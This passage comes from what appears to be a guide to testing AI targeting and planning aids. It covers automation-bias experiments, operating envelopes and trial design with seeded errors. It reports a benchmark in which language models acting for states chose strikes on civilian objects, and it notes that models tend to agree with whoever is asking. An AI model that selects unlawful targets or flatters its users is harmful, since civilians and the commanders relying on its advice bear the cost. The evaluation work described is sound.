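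Evaluators can measure the problem by testing the model on 200 objects that are not on its list, such as combine harvesters and buses. If the model gives 60 of them a military label above the threshold, operators need to know that a label means "closest match on the list", and the display should use those words.

### Language models in planning and intelligence

Many headquarters now use detectors alongside language models, which write text by repeatedly choosing a likely next word based on patterns in a very large collection of writing. In an interview in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), Manson says that every US combatant command uses the Maven Smart System and that American operations against Iran have used it with both computer vision and a language model. Computer vision finds targets in images, and the language model speeds up the work that follows. According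 to GZERO Media (2026), Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included language models and 5,000 afterwards, while people's ability to cross-check them declined.

Plans and intelligence summaries are harder to score than vehicle labels because there may be several good answers. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that AI test results are hard to generalise because outputs are unpredictable and sensitive to small changes in input. The guidebook leaves generative AI testing to later editions. Testers can still examine three common weaknesses directly.

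Text-generating software usually picks each word partly at random from the likely options, so the same request can produce different plans. One good plan in a demonstration is therefore weak evidence that the tool is reliable. Even 30 acceptable plans in 30 runs would not rule out a 10% failure rate, because a tool with that rate would pass all 30 runs about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰). Developers can reduce the randomness, but the tool may then give the same wrong answer every time.

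**Sensitivity to wording.** Suppose a patrol reports "a truck with long tubes near the barn". One officer asks the model to "identify the launcher in this report", while another asks which vehicles the report describes. The first request implies there is a launcher, and Manson notes that models tend to agree with the person asking. Testers can word a request in several ways, keeping the facts the same, and check that the recommendation stays the same. They should also change a fact that matters, such as by adding a school next to the target, and check that the recommendation changes.

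A model's summary might include claims that its source doesn't support. For example, it might summarise the patrol's report as "launcher concealed near barn" when the patrol never mentioned a launcher. Readers couldn't detect the error from the wording, which resembles an ordinary intelligence report. Testers therefore have to compare each statement with its source and check for important omissions. Even a low error rate per statement can leave errors in many summaries. If a summary contains 20 statements, each with a 98% chance of being supported, and the errors are independent, about a third of such summaries will contain at least one unsupported claim (1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33).

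Planning software also produces options much faster than people can check them. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that in a US Air Force exercise called DASH-2, AI tools produced ten plans for striking a set of targets in about eight seconds, while staff using traditional methods took about 16 minutes to produce three. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* notes that the algorithms in these exercises could propose bad or nonsensical options. If an officer needs three minutes to check each plan, checking all ten takes half an hour, longer than the staff took to write their three. The Air Force claimed that in an earlier exercise AI sped up planning sevenfold without making more mistakes than people, but generating more plans at the same error rate also generates more bad ones.

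### A benchmark of simulated targeting decisions

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) measured how three general-purpose language models chose targets. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1 acted for countries in 90 simulated multi-turn crises across three regions. Drinkall counted strikes on civilian objects and on dual-use objects, which serve both civilian and military purposes, and used a simulated casualty value to measure how much civilian harm the models accepted.

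All three models selected strikes on civilian objects, which violates the legal principle of distinguishing civilian from military targets. Breach rates ranged from 16.7% to 66.7%. LLaMA averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, nearly four times Gemini's 0.90. The average casualty value rose from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in later ones, an increase that a test of one decision per model would have missed.

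These results are a good reason to compare models before choosing one, and to test them over a long session. They are weaker evidence of how models would behave in a real headquarters. Drinkall used publicly available models and does not claim to predict how versions adapted for military use would behave. The study also does not assume that each crisis has a correct answer. All three models are old by 2026 standards, so the study's method is now more useful than its ranking of them.

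The models chose the actions themselves, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often human staff would catch a bad proposal or wrongly override the model. Those rates could change which model is safer. Suppose one model proposes four obviously unlawful strikes and a staff officer rejects them all, while another proposes a single strike on a school that an old record lists as a barracks. The second model has the better benchmark score, but its one bad proposal is more likely to get through.

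### An operating envelope that operators can recognise

The product of this step is a written operating envelope. An engineer might write "validated at depression angles of 30 to 60 degrees over temperate summer vegetation". An analyst on a night shift needs to know what that looks like on the screen. For the farmland detector and the language model that summarises its patrol reports, part of the envelope might read:

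| Tested and good enough | Sign that the operator has reached the edge | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Dry roads and open fields | Snow on the ground, or trees covering part of the vehicle | Search the raw video |
| Slanting view | The roof of the vehicle is visible but its sides are not | Ask the pilot for a view from one side |
| Launchers and tanks | Farm equipment nearby, or a label that changes as the drone circles | Get a second source before confirming |
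| Clean lens | Dirt, spray or glare on part of the picture | Do not treat that part as empty |
| Summaries with a source for each claim | A claim with no link to a patrol report | Leave the claim out until someone finds its source |

Operators can more easily recognise the limits of a model when they use it narrowly. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, Major General Luke Cropsey argues that restricting AI to narrow uses gives operators a fairly good idea of what the results should look like, so they can check them. An analyst who uses the detector only to find launchers on open roads will more easily notice a strange result than one who uses it for every vehicle in a province.

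The envelope also depends on the decision. Manson told Bateman about an argument that an algorithm may be good enough for a wartime zone at sea, once civilian ships have had time to leave, even if it can only detect that something is there and can't identify the ship. The absence of civilian and friendly vessels is then part of the envelope. If a fishing boat with a failed engine is still in the zone, the same algorithm is no longer good enough.

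Operators cannot always tell from the screen that the detector is outside its envelope. An analyst would not notice from the video that someone had loaded the wrong version of the model, or that military vehicles had become much rarer since the test. Software can check the version and the sensor before the flight and hide the detector's marks if either is wrong. An intelligence officer can review the estimate of how common targets are, but gradual changes require monitoring in service. The envelope should also list the conditions that nobody tested. If the testers never flew in fog and the envelope omits it, an analyst may assume that the detector works in fog.

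## What operators do with correct and incorrect advice

An operating envelope helps only if operators behave differently when they reach its edge. Experiments are a good way to study this because the experimenters know which advice is wrong, so they can count how often people follow it and how often they reject correct advice.

### Random advice on simulated drone strikes

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, asked participants to play a drone operator deciding whether to fire a missile. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight images for about two-thirds of a second each, half with an enemy symbol and half with a civilian one. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with the answer at random, and the participant could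 change the answer before choosing whether to fire. The researchers warned participants that mistakes could kill children, and did not reveal during the task whether the participant or the robot had been right.

When the robot disagreed, participants changed their answer in 58% of cases in the first experiment, with 135 people, and in 67% in the second, with 423 people online. They reversed their decisions about whether to fire at similar rates. In the first experiment, 72% of initial answers were right, but only 54% of final answers were right after the robot disagreed. In the second, accuracy fell from 65% to 41%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

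The robot's appearance made little difference. People changed their answers in 68% of disagreements with an animated humanoid and 65% of disagreements with a plain machine that displayed its advice in a text box. This matters for decision support, where advice is usually just a label on a screen.

Holbrook and colleagues call this behaviour overtrust, since the advice was worthless and the robot had told participants that it could be wrong. But participants had almost no way to find out how bad the advice was. A robot that was right 90% of the time, with errors unrelated to the participants' own, would have agreed with people who were right 72% of the time in about eight of 12 rounds. The random robot agreed in about six, and nobody could reliably tell the two robots apart in a single session. In the second experiment, participants also rated the robot as better at the task than themselves,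 which would have made switching sensible if true. The experiment therefore shows that people will give up a correct answer to a machine whose record they don't know, but not that they would ignore a bad record if they had one.

Participants did use some judgement. In the first experiment, those who kept their answer after the robot disagreed had been about 66% confident in it, compared with about 49% for those who switched. Participants were also less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse. More worrying for a commander, their confidence rose by about 16 percentage points when the robot agreed, although the agreement was random. An analyst may therefore report being "very sure" only because the software's label matched their own.

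### Civilians and cadets identifying aircraft

For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. They wanted a larger and more varied sample than those in earlier research, such as Mary Cummings's 2004 paper on automation bias in time-critical decision aids. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or an adversary's, using features such as the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds, they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

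Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. This figure includes rounds in which the advice matched their answer, so it is not directly comparable to the much higher rates in the drone experiments. Random advice on a two-way choice contradicts people about half the time. If hardly anyone switched when the advice agreed with them, participants switched in roughly 46% of disagreements.

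People with the least knowledge and experience of AI had an estimated 20% chance of switching their answer after AI advice. The chance peaked at 25% for those in the middle and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret the peak as beginners' overconfidence, in which a little knowledge makes people trust AI too much. But a switch can correct a mistake or cause one, so these figures alone do not show who relied on the AI appropriately. Better evidence comes from people who had done badly in the practice rounds. The share of their switches that led to the right answer rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased.

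The task was also very hard for most people. In five untimed practice rounds, they correctly identified an average of 2.65 aircraft, or 53%, barely better than guessing. They therefore risked little accuracy by taking advice, much less than a trained aircraft spotter would.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same test to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and civilians 9.0%. Those percentages include rounds in which the advice was correct. When the researchers looked only at wrong advice and adjusted for factors such as age, sex and practice scores, they estimated 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians.

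This is good evidence that these cadets followed wrong advice less often than these civilians, but weaker evidence that military training was the reason. The cadets were already better at the task, getting 77% right in practice compared with the civilians' 52%, and five practice rounds give only a rough measure of skill to adjust for. All the cadets attended an American academy, while the civilians came from nine countries. The civilian survey also took place in 2022 and the cadet survey in 2025, after chatbots had become far more familiar. Kahn and colleagues argue that the three-year gap matters little because recognising an aircraft does not depend on knowing about AI, but familiarity with chatbots could still have changed how much people trust AI advice.

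### A time limit, rewards and feedback

Many of the military cases involve hurried reviews, but it is hard to tell from them what effect the hurry had. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) tested a time limit directly. The researchers gave people puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but the right answer is 5 cents. Participants could ask a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly instructed to give the right answer on some puzzles and the tempting wrong one on others, each with a short explanation.

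In the first experiment, people without a chatbot solved 46% of the puzzles. Those with one solved 71% when its answers were right and 32% when they were wrong. They opened the chatbot on a little over half of the puzzles, and the table shows how often they then followed its answers.

| | Followed correct advice | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 93% | 80% |
| Experiment 2, no time limit | 80% | 75% |
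| Experiment 2, 30 seconds per puzzle | 67% | 72% |
| Experiment 3, no reward or feedback | 88% | 80% |
| Experiment 3, reward and feedback | 92% | 58% |

The 30-second limit did not measurably increase how often people followed wrong advice, but it lowered their accuracy on a puzzle without the chatbot from 47% to 33%. People also followed correct advice less often under the limit, perhaps partly because some ran out of time.

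The time limit made people worse at finding the right answer after they had rejected the chatbot's wrong one. In a pooled analysis of all three experiments, it cut the share of wrong answers that people replaced with the right one by about 12 percentage points, to 6%. The share that they replaced with another wrong answer more than doubled, to 14%. An evaluator who counted only rejections would have missed this. If an analyst can answer only "launcher" or "not a launcher", rejecting the wrong answer gives the right one. But an analyst who has to choose among ten vehicle types, or a planner who has to write a new plan, also needs time to find a better answer.

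Extra time is useful only if people can still check the evidence. The drone experiments let people think for as long as they liked, but the symbol had already disappeared, so they could not look at it again. Horowitz and Kahn found that people switched about 3.5 percentage points more often in harder rounds, but those rounds both gave people less time and obscured the aircraft more, so the effect of time alone is unknown. Workload is even less well tested, because none of these experiments gave some people a longer queue than others.

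Rewards and feedback had a larger effect than the time limit. In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% among other participants, and followed its correct answers slightly more often. Their reliance was therefore better calibrated, although they still followed more than half of the wrong answers. The catch-rate formula implies that, even if these participants had replaced every wrong answer they rejected with a right one, they would improve on the chatbot only if it were wrong more than about 16% of the time. Without rewards and feedback, the threshold is about 38%.

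The experiment combined rewards with feedback, so it cannot show which of them helped. If feedback helped, it would be hard to provide during operations, because an analyst may never learn what a marked vehicle was, though a simulator can reveal this immediately.

Practice with known failures is therefore a promising remedy, although there is little direct evidence for it. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. Operators who have trained only on a working system may therefore be badly prepared for one that fails. But the review compared aids, not training courses, and too many staged failures could teach operators to reject good advice. Training that mixes failures with correct outputs in different conditions, and explains each result afterwards,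 would at least give operators a reason to distrust the model over farms and still use it on open roads.

### When operators reject correct advice

Under-reliance gets less attention, partly because people tend to blame a harmful action more than a harmful failure to act, as Kahn and colleagues note. Nearly 60 countries have endorsed a declaration on military AI that calls for training to reduce automation bias. Such training could also lead operators to dismiss real warnings.

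Kahn and colleagues report that both cadets and civilians rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of the rounds they analysed. This figure seems to count many people who had no reason to change their answer, so it is not good evidence that under-reliance is a far bigger problem than automation bias. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, and about 44% of rounds came with AI advice, which makes about 520 easier rounds with advice. The researchers analysed 516, so they seem to have included almost all of them, whether or not the AI contradicted the cadet. The advice would have been correct in about half of these, or 258, and the paper counts 229 rejections of correct advice, which is nearly nine in ten. Cadets who identified most aircraft correctly during practice are very unlikely to have rejected correct advice that often. More probably, the paper counted cadets who gave the right answer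 and kept it as having rejected the AI's advice. Assessors therefore should not use the 45% as a wrongful override rate.

In the chatbot experiments without a time limit, people who opened the chatbot did not follow 7% to 20% of its correct answers, even though they could usually copy its answer directly. If a system is right 95% of the time, rejections at that rate would outnumber the errors that people could catch.

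A visible error is one common cause of under-reliance. Shaw and Nave cite a 2015 study by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey in which people often used an algorithm less after seeing it make a mistake. Suppose a detector got 950 of 1,000 vehicles right in a fair local test, and an analyst then sees it label a bus as a tank. The extra error lowers its measured accuracy only from 95% to 94.9%, which is little reason to abandon it. But if the bus was standing in snow and the test had no snow, the error is a sign that the detector is outside its operating envelope. The sensible response is to distrust its marks in snow and keep using them elsewhere, which is hard for an analyst who remembers the error but not the conditions.

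Operators' confidence in their own ability also affects how they respond to advice. In the nine-country survey, people who got every practice round right switched their answers after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got every round wrong. This is reasonable if the confident people really are better at the task. But Horowitz and Kahn cite research by Chong and colleagues in which high self-confidence led people to reject good advice. People can also blame themselves for an AI's mistakes and go on relying on it, so the operators who most need to question a poor system may keep following its advice.

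Alarm fatigue develops more slowly, as people start to dismiss alerts after seeing too many false ones. In the earlier rare-target example, an analyst who dismissed every mark would be right about 85% of the time but would miss all 90 military vehicles that the software found. None of the experiments described here could produce much alarm fatigue, because each participant made only 7 to 12 main decisions, while a night shift might involve hundreds.

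People may also reject advice because they think a machine should not be giving it. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers in military ethical decisions, one participant wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Others accepted that the machine might have good information but doubted its moral reasoning. Even those who agreed with the advice tended to give their own reasons for it. These comments show what participants thought of the adviser, but not reliably how much it influenced them, since people do not always know what changed their minds. An operator could distrust a computer's advice on whether a strike is justified and still accept its identification of a vehicle.

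Assessors need to find out whether an operator saw the correct output and rejected it, misread it, or never noticed it, because the remedies are different. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes as a case in which a crew rejected a correct output, but the Navy's investigators suggested that the crew misread their screens. If so, telling them to trust Aegis more would not have helped, because they thought they were acting on its data.

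### Context, displayed confidence and explanations

A better display can give operators reasons to disagree with an AI's advice. In *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems*, Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh (2023) asked online volunteers to decide whether a probe should land on Mars. Some first saw information about the conditions, such as dust storms near the landing site. Everyone then saw charts of a proposed landing path, made a decision, saw the AI's recommendation and made a final decision. The study had two experiments with 90 participants each. The AI was always right in one and right 60% of the time in the other.

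When the AI was wrong, people who had seen the conditions agreed with it less often, a statistically significant effect, but they still agreed in roughly 40% of those cases. The AI failed only in particular weather, so the extra screens showed people the sign that its advice was unreliable. A strike cell could do the same by showing the analyst the age of an image or the latest patrol report before the label. Srivastava and colleagues found that this context made the task more demanding, so a headquarters that adds it without allowing more time may lose some of the benefit.

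The researchers also tested whether making people work through the AI's proposal helped, by having some participants mark each of six charts of the landing path as good, bad or maybe. This produced no statistically significant improvement in the team's performance or in situation awareness (people's understanding of what was going on). In the experiment with the unreliable AI, participants who marked the charts agreed with it somewhat closer to the ideal 60% of the time, but with about 15 people in each group, the difference could easily be chance. The measure is also weak, because someone could agree with the AI 60% of the time and still pick the wrong cases. Completing a checklist should not count as proof that an analyst has understood the evidence.

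The aircraft surveys tested a simple form of displayed confidence by describing the AI or the human analyst as either thoroughly tested and trained or still being tested and trained. Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the description was favourable, while the young civilians in the comparison group barely responded to it. Kahn and colleagues treat the cadets' response as a sign of calibrated trust. It would be if the description were true, but "thoroughly tested" advice in the experiment was wrong as often as the rest, so the description could only mislead. Cadets who respond to test results could make good use of an accurate operating envelope, but could also be easily misled by a supplier's tests in the wrong terrain.

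A numerical confidence score has the same problem, because it can be accurate in one place and far too high in another, as with the farmland detector. Shaw and Nave suggest using confidence scores to make people think more carefully, but they did not test the idea.

It is equally uncertain whether explanations help. Shaw and Nave's chatbot explained its answers, and most people who opened it still followed the wrong ones. The experiment had no group without explanations, so it cannot show whether they helped or hurt. In a 2025 review cited by Kahn and colleagues, Romeo and Conti favour designs that make people check outputs independently. They warn that explanations can increase misplaced trust if they are too simple or too hard to follow. For the farm truck, an explanation such as "launcher, because it carries long tubes" would be right about the tubes but would repeat the model's mistake.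 "The training images contained no irrigation trucks" would give the analyst a reason to look again.

### Deciding first and adding a second reviewer

Many proposals would have operators record their own judgement before they see the machine's. Participants in the drone, aircraft and Mars experiments did this, and many still switched to wrong answers. Deciding first is therefore not enough to prevent these switches, especially when people are unsure of their first answer and cannot look at the evidence again.

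Deciding before seeing the advice may still be better than seeing the advice first. None of those three studies included a group that saw the advice first, so they cannot show how many errors deciding first prevented. Kunar's experiments on breast scans compared the two orders and found that searching first worked better. Holbrook and colleagues also cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues on planning healthy meals, in which measures that made people think more analytically reduced their overtrust in an AI. Breast scans are much closer to drone video than meal plans are, although a radiologist can usually look at the same image again and a drone operator may lose sight of a vehicle that drives away.

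A second reviewer helps most when they form an independent view. If they see the first analyst's verdict, it may sway them as much as the software's would. In the comparison of cadets and young civilians, advice supposedly from a human analyst changed people's answers almost as often as advice from an AI, with a difference of about one percentage point or less in both groups. Hiding the first verdict avoids this problem, but Berger and colleagues found in their simulation that a person who never sees the AI's answer can still make the same mistake.

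Working with the same software may make such shared mistakes more likely. In one experiment in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, participants classified images with help from a biased AI and then without it. After the help stopped, they kept making the AI's type of error at about the same rate, and the bias also spread to ambiguous images. Two analysts who have spent months with a detector that labels irrigation trucks as launchers may both have learned to make the same mistake. A better second reviewer might be someone who has worked mainly with raw video or who knows the local farms.

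### From volunteers to trained crews

Horowitz and Kahn defended testing members of the public by arguing that there was no reason to expect people who identify aircraft for a living to behave differently. The later study of cadets, by two of the same researchers and others, weakens that defence because the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as comparable civilians.

Trained crews could do better still. They know their targets and can often ask for another image or call someone who knows the area, which the volunteers in these experiments could not do. Crews may also have seen the system's typical errors in training, while the volunteers in the drone task had never seen the robot before. Holbrook and colleagues say that their task does not resemble real military procedures and call for studies with people who have relevant expertise.

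But crews also face conditions that could make them rely on the machine more than volunteers do. Advice in most of these experiments was wrong about half the time, so an attentive participant had a fair chance of noticing a bad answer. An analyst using a very accurate model would rarely see a wrong output, and might be tired when one appeared. Volunteers were also free to disagree, whereas the Patriot crews of 2003 had learned to trust the system and fire quickly. Kahn and colleagues accept that an order to trust an algorithm more than it deserves could cause harm even if no individual operator is biased. A survey of individuals cannot detect that risk because its respondents are not acting under orders.

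Higher stakes might make an analyst check the software's advice more carefully, or make the analyst afraid to overrule it in case it proves right. The drone volunteers said they took the task seriously and were reluctant to simulate killing, but a laboratory warning cannot reproduce the fear of a missile heading for the crew's own position.

Kahn and colleagues describe their study as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. The participants were cadets in an introductory course who volunteered for a survey of about 12 minutes, and the researchers recommend repeating it with experienced officers, non-commissioned officers and other services. Even without that, there is strong reason to expect crews to follow some wrong advice and reject some correct advice, because both mistakes appear in very different tasks and in real military accidents. The rates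 are much less certain, ranging from about 8% for cadets given wrong advice about aircraft to about 80% for people who asked a chatbot about a puzzle. An assessor who applied the cadets' 8% to a strike cell would be assuming that analysts checking a nearly always correct model late in a night shift behave like students identifying ten aircraft.

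## Designing and running a trial of the whole system

An assessor cannot use a catch rate measured on students or online volunteers, so a trial has to measure it with the people who will use the system. In the trial, operators work with the software in conditions close to those of service, and evaluators seed errors among the outputs to find out whether operators notice them. The Department of Defense's guidebook treats early testing of human-machine teaming and calibrated trust as critical to avoiding costly rework.

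### Choosing and training the operators

A unit that has to send analysts to a trial may well send its best ones. The trial then shows how the system performs with skilled analysts rather than with the full range of people who will use it. Evaluators can avoid this by drawing names at random from the roster of intended users, including the night shift and recent arrivals. They should leave out anyone who helped design the software, because that person already knows where it fails.

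The trial also needs to include everyone whose decisions affect the outcome. In the farmland case, the commander approved the strike without seeing the video, and a trial with analysts alone would miss that. But if analysts and commanders work in cells of four, 20 people give the assessor only five teams to observe.

Operators in the trial should get the same training they would get in service, from the same instructors and for the same number of hours. If the service plans a half-day course but the developers coach the trial's operators for two weeks, the trial tests a different system. Training shapes attitudes as well as skills, so a trial with crews trained to question Patriot would have been little help in predicting how the crews of 2003 would use it.

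Evaluators can tell operators that the software makes mistakes without revealing how many errors they have seeded in the trial or when they will appear. They should explain the seeded errors afterwards and promise beforehand to keep individual results out of personnel files, since an analyst worried about promotion may check every mark far more carefully than usual.

### Comparing people, the model and both together

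Each set of scenarios needs separate results for people working without the model, the model working without people, and people using the model. Running the model alone takes little effort, because a computer applies it to the same video and treats every mark above the threshold as approved.

Comparing people with and without the software takes more care. If every analyst works without it in the morning and with it in the afternoon, the afternoon results may be better because the analysts have had practice, or worse because they are tired. If the analysts see the same video twice, they will remember some of the vehicles. A simple solution for 20 analysts is to prepare two sets of equally hard video and divide the analysts at random into four groups of five:

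| Group | First session | Second session |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Set A without the model | Set B with the model |
| 2 | Set B without the model | Set A with the model |
| 3 | Set A with the model | Set B without the model |
| 4 | Set B with the model | Set A without the model |

Practice, tiredness and any difference between the sets then affect both conditions about equally. Analysts working without the model should get the same time, maps and patrol reports as those working with it.

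In the earlier rare-target example, the model alone marked 90 military vehicles and 495 civilian ones, and careful analysts using it approved 86 and 50. Suppose that analysts without the model approve 70 military vehicles and 20 civilian ones. With the model, they find 16 more military vehicles but also wrongly approve 30 more civilian ones. Judging whether this is an improvement requires deciding how much each kind of error matters.

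### Seeding the errors

The seeded errors should resemble those the model makes where it will be used. The best source is the local test of the model, which has already produced real mistakes, such as irrigation trucks labeled as launchers. The hazard analysis adds errors that a model test would not reveal, such as a correct label on an outdated image. Some seeded errors should be objects the software fails to mark, because operators may stop searching the parts of the screen it leaves blank.

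Before the trial, two or three specialists should try to find each error using only the information that operators will have, but with no time limit. If the specialists cannot tell that a truck is a farm truck, more care would not have stopped an analyst from confirming the system's mistake. The assessment should still report that error as a limit of the system, but should exclude it from the catch rate because including it would make the operators look careless.

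It's better to prepare perhaps 60 errors and give each analyst a different 15. If every analyst saw the same 15, the result might depend on one image that happened to be very hard. The order should be random, or analysts may learn that something odd turns up every twenty minutes.

Evaluators then vary the conditions identified in the hazard analysis. They might send some analysts 20 marks an hour and others 60, or have each analyst work at both speeds. They might also add snow, cut the link to the patrol log or run a session at the end of a night shift. Queue length deserves particular attention because the experiments on over-reliance did not vary it. But each added condition leaves fewer errors for each combination of conditions. If evaluators split 300 seeded errors evenly across two speeds and two kinds of weather, each combination gets only 75.

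### What to record

A mission outcome is a result that a commander would care about even if the software did not exist, such as how many launchers the team finds before they fire, how many civilian vehicles it approves for attack, and how long it takes. IDA, a research institute that advises the Pentagon, argues in a briefing on human-machine teams that measuring the person and the machine separately is not enough. It calls for team measures that are quantitative, objective and relevant to the mission.

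Catch rates and wrongful override rates help explain those outcomes but cannot replace them. An analyst who spends ten minutes on every mark may catch nearly all the errors, but an enemy launcher may fire on a friendly column during that time.

In 2024, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) issued guidance on these human measurements, the *Human Systems Integration Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Capabilities Framework*. It covers 13 concepts and advises evaluators to link each person's actions with their survey answers and interview. A trial lasting a few days cannot measure all 13 well. For the farmland detector, the essential ones besides reliance are what operators know about the situation, how much they trust the software and how hard they are working.

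The best-known way to measure operators' awareness is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), developed by the engineer Mica Endsley in the 1980s. Evaluators pause a simulation at a moment operators cannot predict, blank the screens and ask questions. Some questions are about facts, such as how many marks are waiting. Others are about what the facts mean, such as which mark rests on an image older than the latest patrol report, or about what will happen next, such as which friendly unit will soon come within range. Evaluators score the answers against the simulation's record.

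By pausing a trial to question participants, SAGAT can reveal that the analyst knows an image is old while the commander believes it is new, before anyone approves a strike. But it relies on memory, and an operator who forgets when an image was taken might have checked before acting. An operator can also know that a truck has sprinklers and still accept the wrong label. Pauses may lead people to focus on whatever the last questions covered, so evaluators should measure speed in sessions without pauses. The technique only works in simulations because evaluators cannot pause a real battle.

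The Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST) measures operators' trust in a system by asking them to rate their agreement with nine statements on a scale from 1 to 7. Some statements cover whether operators understand the system and its limits, and others cover whether it performs well enough to rely on. Operators can answer in a couple of minutes, and evaluators can compare the answers across versions of the software.

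TOAST measures how much operators say they trust the software, not whether it deserves that trust or whether they act on it. Evaluators learn more by using the scale after each condition. If the average score is 5.5 over dry roads and 5.4 in snow, while the model's accuracy has fallen from 95% to 60%, the operators either have not noticed the change or do not think it matters, and the average alone does not show which.

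People use NASA's Task Load Index to rate the workload of a task on six scales, which *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (2025) lists as mental, physical and temporal demand, performance, effort and frustration. A low rating can mean that the system made the work easier, or that the analyst approved every mark without looking, so workload ratings need to be reported alongside the catch rate.

Linking each analyst's decisions, ratings and interview answers can show why they made a mistake. Suppose two analysts both confirm the same farm truck as a target. The first rates the workload as low and trust as high, and says in the interview that the software "checks for farm equipment", which it does not. The second rates the time pressure as extreme and trust as low, and says there was no time to open the raw video. Better training might help the first analyst, while the second needs a shorter queue.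 Averages over all 20 analysts would show moderate trust and moderate workload, and suggest neither remedy. People don't always know why they made a decision, so instead of relying on a general explanation, interviewers should replay the screen recording and ask what the analyst was looking at.

### How many operators a trial needs

Suppose 20 operators face 15 seeded errors each and miss 60 of the 300. The miss rate, p, is 20%, so the catch rate is 80%. If the 300 results were independent, the usual 95% interval for the miss rate would be

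p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

With n = 300, the estimate is 20%, plus or minus 4.5 percentage points. But the results are not independent, because careless operators miss more errors than careful ones. Fifteen results from one person contain less information than one result from each of 15 people.

Statisticians describe this with a within-operator correlation, ρ, which is 0 if operators are all alike and 1 if each operator catches either everything or nothing. With m errors per operator, it inflates the variance by

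1 + (m − 1)ρ

A correlation of 0.1 corresponds to operators whose true miss rates vary around 20% with a standard deviation of about 13 points. With 15 errors per operator, even this correlation multiplies the variance of the estimated miss rate by 2.4, so the 300 results are only as informative as 125 independent ones. The interval widens to about 13% to 27%.

Adding errors is a poor way to narrow it. The table shows the interval for the same 20% miss rate and the same correlation.

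| Operators | Errors each | Total errors | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15 | 300 | 13.0% to 27.0% |
| 20 | 30 | 600 | 13.7% to 26.3% |
| 40 | 15 | 600 | 15.0% to 25.0% |
| 110 | 15 | 1,650 | 17.0% to 23.0% |

A trial with 20 operators could not bring the margin below about 5.5 points even with an unlimited number of errors, because it would still have sampled only 20 people. Trials with the tens of participants that Helmer and colleagues expect will usually need to report a wide range for the catch rate. That range accounts only for chance, not for unrepresentative operators or unusually easy errors.

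Comparisons between conditions can be more precise than the rates themselves. If every operator works at both 20 and 60 marks an hour, a careless operator raises the miss rate in both conditions, and most of that effect disappears when evaluators subtract one rate from the other. This is a good reason to have the same operators work in both conditions where time allows.

### The problem of rare errors

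The seeded errors are the main threat to a trial's validity. An analyst who finds a mistake every few minutes will start to look for the next one. In service, the same analyst might see none in a whole shift, and the experiments on rare targets give good reason to expect people to miss more then. A trial full of errors would therefore tend to overstate the catch rate. It may also overstate the wrongful override rate, since suspicious analysts reject more correct marks.

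The effect could be large enough to change a decision. Suppose a model is 95% accurate and operators wrongly override 2% of its correct outputs. If they catch 80% of its errors, the final error rate is 2.9%. If they catch only 50% in service, the final error rate is 4.4%, which is hardly better than the model's own 5%.

Evaluators still seed many errors because trials with realistic error rates take so long. The table shows how much work one operator must do to encounter 15 errors, spending 30 seconds on each output.

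| Share of outputs that are wrong | Outputs to review | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30 | 15 minutes |
| 5% | 300 | 2.5 hours |
| 1% | 1,500 | 12.5 hours |

At the 1% rate, 20 operators would need 250 hours between them. The most direct solution is to run all of these hours over a week or two of exercises. This takes analysts away from their jobs, but it also lets evaluators observe boredom and fatigue.

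Evaluators could instead ask 100 operators to review 300 outputs each. At a 1% error rate, each operator would see about three errors, and the trial would still include 300 errors and take 250 hours of review. Because each person contributes fewer results, the interval narrows from 13–27% to about 15–25%. But 100 trained operators would be hard to find, and for a new system the whole force may not have that many.

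A cheaper remedy is to show some operators outputs with a high error rate and others outputs with a lower one. If operators catch 80% of the errors when a fifth of the outputs are wrong and 65% when one in 50 is, the assessor knows that they catch a smaller share when errors are rarer, and roughly how much smaller over that range. Extrapolating to one error in 500 would be a guess.

Evaluators can also begin every session with an hour of correct outputs and score the first seeded error separately, since no earlier error has made operators suspicious. This costs very little, but each operator has only one first error, so the result is imprecise. If eight of 20 operators miss theirs, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate runs from about 19% to 64%.

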